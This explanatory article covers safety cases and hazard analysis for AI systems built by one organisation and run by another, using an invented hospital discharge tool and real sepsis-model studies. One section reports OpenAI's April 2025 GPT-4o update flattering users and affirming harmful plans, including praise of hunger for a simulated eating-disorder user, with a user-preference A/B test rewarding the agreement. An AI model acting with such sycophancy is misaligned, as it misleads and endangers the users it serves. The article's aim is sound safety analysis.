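# Safety cases for AI systems that one organisation builds and another operates, and whose failures are hard to trace

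## What is a safety case, and why is it harder to write when someone else runs the system?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually before a decision to build, license or start up something dangerous. A reviewer tests the argument, and a board or regulator makes the decision. Around 2024, researchers, governments and a few AI companies began to propose safety cases for AI systems. The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments of this form about any property, including security and reliability.

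*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective (how safe is safe enough), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Whoever writes the safety case bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The scope is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal. For example, an argument that a drug pump is safe on a staffed ward gives a patient very little reason to think the same pump is safe to use alone at home.

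### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led Parliament to set up a licensing scheme in 1959, which the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, dates the first adoption of safety cases to that Act. Today, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Condition 23 of the standard licence requires the holder to produce an adequate safety case, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains.

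Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. The inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to safety cases in the North Sea oil industry. The King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988 changed how railway companies assessed risk, and privatisation, which split one operator into many, prompted formal safety case regulations in 1994. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard in 1996. Barrell (1992), then head of the British offshore safety regulator, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it often takes a major accident to focus attention on weak regulation.

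What these industries moved away from was the checklist. Under the older, prescriptive approach a regulator wrote technical rules and a company showed that it had followed them. A company could satisfy every rule without understanding its own risks, and rules written for one generation of technology fitted the next one badly. Under a goal-based approach the regulator sets the goal and the company must argue that it has reached it. "We tested the system with the best available methods" is therefore not a safety case. The author still has to explain why passing those tests is a good reason to believe the system safe enough. (Critics answer that safety cases can decay into box-ticking too.)

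In these industries, the people who ran the plant also owned the safety case. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to expect a case that clearly belongs to those with direct responsibility for safety, and whose main purpose is to help them manage the facility. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, likewise held that operators should satisfy themselves first and the regulator second. Designers and suppliers contributed, but one organisation normally had access to both the case and the plant and could compare them.

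### Hazards, risks and an invented hospital tool

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of an aircraft that pitches down without a command from the pilot. Both have long worked on safety-critical software, and they stress that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment. American aviation authorities, for example, certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certify software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

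Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to apply the method to advanced AI, uses a grid from civil aviation that sets five levels of likelihood against five of severity and requires more severe outcomes to be less likely. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures are in place.

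The organisations and figures in this example are invented. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor signs a discharge summary, which is a letter telling the patient's family doctor the diagnosis, the treatment, and which medicines the hospital started, stopped or changed. An AI laboratory has trained a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A software firm has used that model to build a tool that reads the patient's record and drafts the summary. One hundred hospitals each use the tool to draft 20,000 summaries a year, about 55 a day, for a yearly total of 2 million.

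The laboratory is the developer, which trains the model. The software firm is the integrator, which builds a product on someone else's model. Each hospital is an operator, which uses the product in its own work (EU law says "deployer"). One hazard is a signed summary that doesn't mention that the hospital stopped a blood thinner. The harm comes later, outside the hospital, when the family doctor renews the prescription.

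### One argument in two notations

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is the test report, study or record that the author offers to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Context defines the claim's terms and the conditions under which it applies. Since a safety case can run to hundreds of pages, engineers often draw its structure as a diagram.

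The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional community, maintains it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) claims are called goals and references to evidence are called solutions. A strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A fragment of the software firm's case might read:

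- Goal 1: Medication errors in the tool's drafts pose an acceptably low risk to patients after discharge.
- Context for goal 1: Adult patients at the 100 hospitals. A medication error is a medicine missing, added or wrongly dosed by comparison with the record.
- Strategy: Argue that drafts seldom contain such errors, and that doctors correct most of those that do.
- Goal 2: At most one draft in a thousand contains a medication error.
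- Solution for goal 2: Report of a trial in which pharmacists found four errors in 10,000 drafts.
- Goal 3: Doctors correct most of these errors before they sign.
- Solution for goal 3: Report of a study in which 20 doctors reviewed drafts with planted errors.
- Assumption behind the strategy: Doctors on the wards give each draft as much time as the doctors in the study did.

In the diagram, goals are drawn as rectangles, strategies as parallelograms and solutions as circles. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context. The diagram cannot contain loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

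The other common notation, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, was developed by the firm Adelard and has fewer parts. The goals above become claims, the strategy becomes an argument, and the two reports become evidence. The definition of a medication error goes into the text of the claim instead of its own box. An author may leave out the argument element where the step is obvious. The reasoning and its weak points are the same in either notation. SCSC warn that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

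A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. If the 10,000 trial drafts all came from three teaching hospitals, the pharmacists' count might be accurate and still show little about the other 97 hospitals. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, gives this kind of mismatch between evidence and claim as an example, along with unsupported inferences. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies such as circular arguments. In GSN a dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks an element that the challenge has defeated. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to refute every defeater before the case is finished, or openly accept it as a residual risk, because they regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main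 dangers in this work.

Adelard note that an explicit assumption in GSN can mark a claim that another party will deal with, and the assumption in the fragment does this. Only the hospital, not the software firm, can give a ward doctor four more minutes per patient, and the hospital did not write the argument.

### The developer knows the model, the operator knows the ward

In the invented example, knowledge and control are spread like this:

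| Organisation | Can see | Can change | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (developer) | Training data, its own test results, the volume of requests from the firm | The model, its built-in safeguards, the date on which an old version is withdrawn | Patient records, the drafts (the contract bars it from reading them), the doctors' checks |
| Software firm (integrator) | Its instructions to the model, the drafts, the edits doctors make | The instructions, the parts of the record that reach the model, the screen layout, the choice of model | The model's training and inner workings, what happens to patients afterwards |
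| Each hospital (operator) | Records, workload on the wards, complaints, readmissions | Who checks the drafts and for how long, staff training, whether to use the tool at all | The model, most of the firm's test data, the other 99 hospitals |

A different contract would move some of these lines. But no row contains everything that the small argument above needs.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers (1) describe the environment, (2) state what the system is to do in it, (3) analyse the hazards, (4) write safety requirements, and (5) check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then (6) specify how the system will work, (7) build it and verify that it meets the requirements, and (8) assemble the safety case. Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 hard, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its output.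 With general-purpose models, steps 1 to 5 are also hard for the makers, who intend the models as components for a wide range of products and so do not know the environment. Those steps fall to the people who build applications.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures to step 5, and often from there to earlier steps. Their chief example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This record suggests that a laboratory could test its AI model very thoroughly and still leave the most failure-prone part of the work undone. It does not prove that testing the model is the easier half, because aviation has decades of practice at verification and AI has nothing comparable.

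Most proposals for AI safety cases have been written from the laboratory's point of view. Buhl and colleagues define a developer as an organisation that trains complete frontier systems, and they explicitly exclude companies that build products on them. They often expect a setting in which many users can do open-ended things with the system. That includes writing discharge summaries, but only because it includes almost any use. Clymer and colleagues do ask developers to justify their assumptions about the deployment setting, for instance that companies with access to the model will keep to the terms of service. For the hospital tool, the matching assumption is that tired doctors in 100 hospitals read every draft properly, and the laboratory has no evidence on whether they do.

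Having the hospital write the whole safety case does not help much. The hospital can describe its wards and patients better than anyone, but it cannot support a claim about how the model will behave on records unlike those it has already seen. The laboratory does not have a complete answer either. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that current methods for learned models, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), give very low confidence even to the people who use them.

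### Nothing burns down

The second difficulty would remain even if all three organisations pooled what they know. Suppose the firm is right that one draft in a thousand contains a medication error and that doctors catch three out of four. Across 2 million summaries a year, that makes 2,000 faulty drafts, and doctors sign and send 500 of them. Each hospital sends about five, or one every ten weeks or so, from different wards and signed by different doctors. Many will do no harm. Where one does, the letter looks like an ordinary slip by a busy doctor, of the kind that happened before the tool arrived. This is a diffuse failure, meaning many small, plausible errors spread so thinly that no single event reveals the problem.

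The usual safety objective for frontier AI doesn't help decide whether 500 letters are too many, because it limits the probability of a severe event and the letters are not an event. In the sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, unacceptable risk means a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and their paper covers only catastrophic risks. Bloomfield and Rushby object to this narrow focus. They argue that minor risks may become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale, and that someone still has to make value judgements to weigh many small harms against one industrial accident.

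The gap is more serious because new safety duties have historically followed inquiries into accidents that could be traced. After Windscale, Piper Alpha and Clapham, investigators had a date, a site and a list of things that had gone wrong. A hospital letter that leaves out a tablet does not lead to a public inquiry. The hospital that hears from the harmed patient has perhaps five such letters a year, each signed by a doctor, which makes the errors hard to trace to the model. The firm can count only the errors that doctors corrected, and the laboratory, which could retrain the model, receives no report.

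## What makes a failure diffuse, and why does nobody notice it?

The letters in the hospital example go wrong at a low, steady rate, and the sheer number of letters turns that rate into harm. Failures can be diffuse in other ways too, and the differences matter because different people are placed to notice them. For the hospital tool there are four kinds:

- A low error rate over many uses. One draft in a thousand leaves out a medicine, with no pattern to which one.
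- The same error in many organisations at once. The tool writes "daily" for a drug that patients take once a week. All 100 hospitals receive the fault on the same day, and each meets it a few times a year.
- Slow drift. The tool was accurate at release, but hospitals redesign their record forms and start using new drugs, and over three years the error rate triples.
- Interaction. The model, the firm's software and the hospital's record system each work as specified, and together they leave something out.

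One fault can be of several kinds at once, as both of the real cases below are.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list four features that under-recognised failures of deployed AI share. The failures are plausible, so they pass for ordinary operation. They are distributed across models, interfaces, people and institutions, and they build up over time. They also weaken the human checks that would have caught them. The last feature is the most awkward for a safety case, which will often count the human check as a separate safeguard. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are, so it is better used as a guide to what to look for than as evidence that a particular system has the problem.

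### One harm per hospital every ten years

Suppose the doctors check more carefully than in the earlier estimate. The tool omits a medication change from one summary in 1,000, doctors catch 90% of the omissions, and 5% of the rest harm a patient. (All three figures are invented.)

| | All 100 hospitals, per year | One hospital, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Drafts that omit a medication change | 2,000 | 20 |
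| Omissions that doctors miss | 200 | 2 |
| Omissions that harm a patient | 10 | 0.1 |

Ten patients a year come to harm across the 100 hospitals, or one per hospital every ten years. In a typical year, about 90 of the hospitals see no harm. If the harms are independent, the chance that a given hospital sees two in the same year is about one in 200. A hospital that investigates its one case will probably attribute it to the doctor who signed, and it may have replaced the tool before the next case occurs.

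The total number of harms depends on the doctors as much as on the model. If they catch 80% of omissions instead of 90%, harms double to 20 a year, even though the AI hasn't changed. A single hospital would go from one harm in ten years to one in five, which is far too small a change to show up in its own figures.

The 90% figure may be too high. An omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, and doctors rarely encounter one. If 20 doctors share the signing at one hospital, each signs 1,000 summaries a year, about one of which has an omission. The doctor's other checks of the medicines list against the record find nothing, so the doctor learns from experience that the drafts are fine. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. Repeated satisfactory use increases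 reliance, and serious failures are too rare to bring it back down.

They call the end state "fictional human oversight", in which a person nominally reviews the output but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it independently. This is hard to distinguish from a good tool using the hospital's logs. If doctors sign 98% of drafts unchanged, either the drafts are very good or the doctors have stopped reading them.

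The multiplication in the table also assumes that the omissions doctors miss are as dangerous as the ones they catch. The true figure could be lower than ten, because doctors may be quick to spot a missing blood thinner and slow to spot a missing vitamin. It could also be higher, because the patients with the longest medicine lists are the ones whose letters are hardest to check.

### The same sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

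Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of a large share of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic had trained the model on data from three healthcare organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

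Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

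Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The company had answered a different question, roughly whether the model could predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, and Singh said its analysis was not wrong.

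The timing of the model's predictions may also help to explain why hospitals did not notice. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded everything after the first sign that doctors were acting on a suspicion of sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The model's inputs included clinicians' own orders, so its score tended to rise once they had become worried. Anyone who looked back through a patient's chart would have found a high score beside a diagnosis of sepsis, and the model would have seemed to work. Hospitals had always missed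 some cases of sepsis, and the patients the model missed looked like those cases.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication for hospital managers, that several organisations had studied the model in other clinical workflows and published positive effects on patients. This is a fair point, because an AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and a hospital with a good response team might get some benefit from a mediocre ranking. But that benefit would not make the figure Epic gave its customers accurate.

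Later work has confirmed the low figure and shown how much it varies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering about 923,000 stays and found a figure of 0.65. Two of the three come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods, so the pooled data are less independent than their size suggests. The third covers nine hospitals in one network, where the same model scored from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A careful test at one hospital would therefore have shown rather little about how well the model worked at another.

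In 2022 Epic released a second version, which used a different method and could be adjusted to each hospital's data. This time the vendor's figures held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. With the new version's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between one in eight and one in four of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so one copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong.

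This better result warrants caution for two reasons. The researchers counted sepsis only when doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not appear as misses. All four systems had also tuned the model to their own patients first.

According to Epic figures in the same paper, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan result appeared in a leading medical journal. Even a well-known fault of this kind can persist, because each hospital has to decide separately whether the finding applies to its own wards.

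### Drift that people notice and drift that they don't

The sepsis model's alert rate also changed over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. Three weeks before a health system's first case, 9% of patients set off an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 21% did. The number of alerts per day rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained that there were too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

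The researchers did not measure accuracy, and part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Staff noticed the change because it was large and fast and interrupted nurses at work. If the model had instead raised half as many alerts as it should, nothing would have prompted anyone to complain.

Slower changes are harder to study because vendors seldom let outsiders run their models on old data. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues built imitations instead, using the types of input that Epic had disclosed. They trained the models on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 at one Boston hospital and tested them on later years. The AUROC of one neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.525 by 2017–2019. Much of the fall came from an administrative change in October 2015, when the hospital adopted a new edition of the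 standard diagnosis codes. The network had learned the old codes and could not use the new ones. A version without diagnosis codes among its inputs fell only from 0.716 to 0.671.

The larger drop is probably not the best guide to Epic's product, because the first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers' own logistic regression fell from 0.706 to 0.626, and removing the diagnosis codes did not reduce the fall. They also note that hospitals can retrain a model, which their test did not allow for. The experiment still shows that a clerical change with no connection to AI can make a model perform worse without producing an error message. In the hospital example, the people who redesign the record forms may not know that the summary tool reads them.

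### When every part works as specified

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call it a "cascade" when components pass inputs and outputs to each other and so change each other's effects. Their example is an invented workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A bought-in classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis, the company's server supplies its crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply based on that plan. A passing complaint has become a high-priority case with a formal report, and it is hard to say which component was at fault.

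The paper looks at cascades through the components whose effects compound and the organisations that control them, each of which normally sees only its own part. Neumann and Singh argue that the usual audits miss cascades for different reasons. Audits of a model examine it apart from the product. Audits of a finished application examine only its outputs, so they may detect a failure without finding where or why it happened.

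The second kind of audit might be enough for a hospital that only has to decide whether to stop using a tool, but it is not enough for anyone who has to repair the tool. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it does not establish how often cascades do serious harm.

A cascade might arise in the discharge tool even though each part would pass its own test. The hospital's record system moves a stopped medicine from the current list to a history page. The software firm sends the model only the current list and the last three days of notes, because long inputs are slow and expensive. The model writes only what it finds in that text, as the laboratory trained it to do. The doctor checks each line of the draft against the record and finds every line correct. But if the hospital stopped a blood thinner on the second day of a ten-day stay, the letter doesn't say so. The average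 error rate might still be one in a thousand, but the errors would fall almost entirely on patients with long stays.

Because the sepsis model raises so many false alerts, many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one has fired, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend something similar. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined how muting affects accuracy. They used 31,951 hospital visits in the Tufts system near Boston, where the model's second version was running without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest relevant score. It was 0.62 when they assessed the scores hour by hour, which is closer to how a nurse meets the alerts, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting for eight hours after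 each alert, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the mute is still on when a true alert would have come. The model and the mute button both worked as designed. The exact numbers may not apply to other hospitals, since Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon in the four health systems that had tuned it, but they did not measure how muting affected these scores.

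### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Parts can also interact badly inside a single company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of being honest or helpful. It flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. One user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for and received affirmations celebrating hunger, according to a news article titled *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

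OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released a new version of its model. The new version generally did well on the standard test sets. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to release the new version. It later called that decision wrong.

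The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test had a related weakness because it measured whether users liked the model. People tend to like agreement, so sycophancy improved the score. This is a clear example of the last feature Kasneci and Kasneci list, a failure that weakens the means of correcting it.

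Even so, OpenAI found the fault within days. Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April the company could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

We cannot infer from this case that diffuse failures generally surface so quickly. The people who received the flattery could recognise it and show it to others, and the company that had trained the model also ran the service, so it could withdraw the update everywhere at once. A patient, however, cannot see that a letter has left out a tablet. There is also a selection effect, because only faults that somebody noticed can be studied.

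OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and will block a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had expected the update to be subtle, had not announced it proactively, and had said too little about the changes in its release notes. If the laboratory in the hospital example handled an update the same way, the software firm would have to discover the change from its own drafts.

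## How can hazards be found when nothing visibly breaks?

A hospital that sees one harmed patient in ten years cannot learn much from its own accidents. The alternative is hazard analysis, in which a team works out on paper how a system could become dangerous, preferably before anyone uses it. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that over 100 techniques are in industrial use, though analysts regularly apply only a few. The four below start from a hazard, a part, an intended output and a decision, respectively, and the starting point strongly affects what the analyst misses.

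### Fault trees and failure modes

Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from a known hazard and works down to its causes. The analyst writes the hazard at the top, asks what could directly produce it, joins the answers with "and" or "or", and repeats this until the events are basic enough to estimate. The aim is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the hazard. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) uses the example of a train that departs with its doors open. One cut set is a broken optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors. In the paper's safety case, each cut set becomes a goal, and the evidence for that goal is a design change that removes the combination.

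For the hospital tool, the hazard at the top of the fault tree might be a signed summary that omits the fact that the hospital stopped a blood thinner. This happens if the draft leaves out the change and the doctor doesn't notice. The draft might leave it out because the firm's software never sent that page of the record, or because the model skipped it. Multiplying the probabilities of the omission and the doctor missing it gives 200 faulty letters a year on the earlier figures. This is only valid if the doctor's chance of missing an omission doesn't depend on what caused it. A fault tree also doesn't help with a hazard that nobody thought to put at the top.

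Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts, asks how each could fail, and traces the effect on the whole system. In the train example, one failure mode is a door controller miscalculating the door's position. The analyst scores each failure mode for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to work on first. The detection score helps with diffuse failures because it gives more weight to failures that are hard to notice. On scales from 1 to 10, an omitted blood thinner might score 8 × 2 × 9 = 144, while a crash of the drafting screen might score 3 × 6 × 1 = 18.

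But someone has to put the omission on the list first. An engineer who asks how the firm's software could fail will probably write "sends nothing" or "sends another patient's notes". They may never list "sends only the last three days of notes", because the specification requires the software to do that.

### HAZOP on a list of medicines

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can find hazards even when no part has failed, because it looks for deviations from what the designers intended. The chemical company ICI developed the method in the early 1960s, according to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the British Ministry of Defence. A team from several disciplines applies a set of guidewords to each intended flow or output. For every deviation that seems possible, the team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

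McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give four guidewords: omission, commission, too much and other than. Applied to the list of medicines in a draft summary, they might produce this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | What the doctor sees before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The list leaves out a blood thinner that the hospital stopped | The change is on a history page that the software does not send | A tidy list with no wrong line |
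| Commission | The list includes an antibiotic that the patient never received | A note said the team was considering it | An extra line to compare with the record |
| Too much | The list includes all 40 medicines from a ten-day stay | The firm's instructions ask for "all medicines" | Forty correct lines, one of which matters |
| Other than | The list names a different drug with a similar name | A ward note contains a misspelling | A plausible drug at a plausible dose |

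The "too much" row would be easy to overlook without the guideword, because every line in that draft is correct. The last column isn't part of a standard HAZOP, but it is worth adding when the main safeguard is a person reading the output.

HAZOP works well here because a list of medicines has a clear purpose, so the team can say what would count as a deviation. Deviations are much harder to define for "a helpful answer" from a general-purpose model. The method also examines one output at a time, and the table above doesn't explain why an omission might go uncorrected for three years.

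### STPA across four organisations and people

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with that last question. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every part met its specification. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the software registered the vibration as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. On a ferry in Washington state, rental cars disabled themselves because their anti-theft devices reacted to any movement with the engine off.

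Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, its current picture of the process. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains that the lander's command to stop the engines was correct for a spacecraft on the ground, but the process model was wrong.

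In step 1 the analyst names the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. For the discharge tool, the loss is a patient harmed by the wrong medicine after leaving hospital. The hazard is a signed summary that misstates the patient's medicines. One constraint reverses the hazard by requiring signed summaries to state the medicines correctly. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when the hazard occurs anyway. Here, someone would have to find and correct a wrong summary before the family doctor next prescribes, but nobody has that job yet.

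Step 2 is a model of who controls what. To find the feedback each controller needs, the analyst takes its responsibilities, asks what it must know to carry them out, and asks which signal would provide that knowledge. A brake controller that has to prevent skids must know whether the wheels are skidding, so it needs their speeds. The same exercise for the discharge tool gives:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it gets | Feedback it lacks |
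|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Releases and withdraws versions of the model | Volume of requests, its own tests | Whether drafts got worse after an update |
| Software firm | Chooses the model version and the text it receives | Doctors' edits | Omissions that doctors missed, changes to hospitals' record forms |
| Hospital management | Sets staffing and rules for checking | Complaints, share of drafts signed unchanged | How many errors doctors miss, what other hospitals have found |
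| Doctor | Edits, rejects or signs the draft | The draft, the pages of the record that the doctor opens | Which pages the tool did not read, what happened to the patient |

Most of the gaps in the last column concern letters sent with errors. The family doctor is often the first person who could discover such an error, but has no routine way to tell the firm or the laboratory. A reporting link in every letter would provide one, but a family doctor who renews the blood thinner has noticed nothing to report. The hospital would therefore also need someone to compare a sample of signed letters with the full records.

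Step 3 asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways, and for the firm's trial and introduction of a new model version they might be:

- Not provided: The firm keeps an old version that has a known fault with doses.
- Provided: The firm introduces a version that leaves out more of the stopped medicines.
- Wrong time or order: The firm switches all 100 hospitals before it has compared old and new drafts.
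- Wrong duration: The firm ends the trial after a week at one hospital. That is about 385 drafts, and an error rate of one in a thousand would produce no errors at all in two such weeks out of three.

Step 4 is to find reasons why someone would take the unsafe action. Suppose the new version writes more fluent drafts but omits more medicines. Doctors make fewer edits, because the drafts read well and an omission leaves nothing to edit. The firm sees the number of edits fall, concludes that the drafts have improved, and introduces the new version everywhere. No part has failed and nobody has been careless, but the analysis still produces a specific requirement. The firm must not treat fewer edits as evidence of better drafts without an independent check.

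Leveson and Thomas also ask why a safe instruction might have no effect. A hospital could order doctors to check every draft against the full record but give them no time to do it.

### Translating a model's general weaknesses

The STPA table mostly covers information that fails to reach the laboratory and the firm, but information about the model's weaknesses also has to reach the people who understand the wards. Laboratories describe these weaknesses in general terms, such as "distributional shift", which means that conditions in use differ from those in the training data. That term is too general for a HAZOP team to assess as a hazard in a discharge letter.

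McDermid and colleagues propose treating such weaknesses as "deviation classes", which each user of the model would interpret for a particular setting. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. The general question is whether the move could make the car choose an unsafe path, and the specific ones are whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look the same mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects the distance at which the car can detect them.

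Suppose the laboratory reports that the model in the hospital tool tends to overlook details in very long inputs. The firm would ask which patients have the longest records, and would find that they are often the ones who take the most medicines. Sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's 2025 update, might appear as a draft discharge letter that repeats a ward doctor's mistaken diagnosis even though the test results contradict it. A laboratory that has never seen a patient record would not think of these risks, and neither would a hospital that has never heard of the model's weaknesses.

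McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. In a conventional system, an engineer can say exactly what behaviour a deviation departs from. McDermid and colleagues think extending this to general-purpose models needs more conceptual and experimental work. They suggest laboratories could also derive the classes from their own results, including red-teaming and field tests. In either case, the method depends on laboratories telling their customers what goes wrong.

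### Costs, and whether STPA finds more

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) considers whether the companies that build the most capable models should use STPA. Their safety frameworks at the time mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius concludes that STPA should complement existing model tests and capability thresholds because it can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, though he does not claim that only STPA could find them. He compared his results with a sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive, so we don't know how much STPA would add to a thorough analysis by another method.

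Mylius's evidence on how much work the analysis takes comes from a pilot at Google on the reliability of a service, not on AI. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about those defects in advance. Mylius adds that a company can reuse much of the analysis for other products. The analysis also links every cause to a hazard and a loss, which makes it easier to see which parts of a safety case to revise when the system changes.

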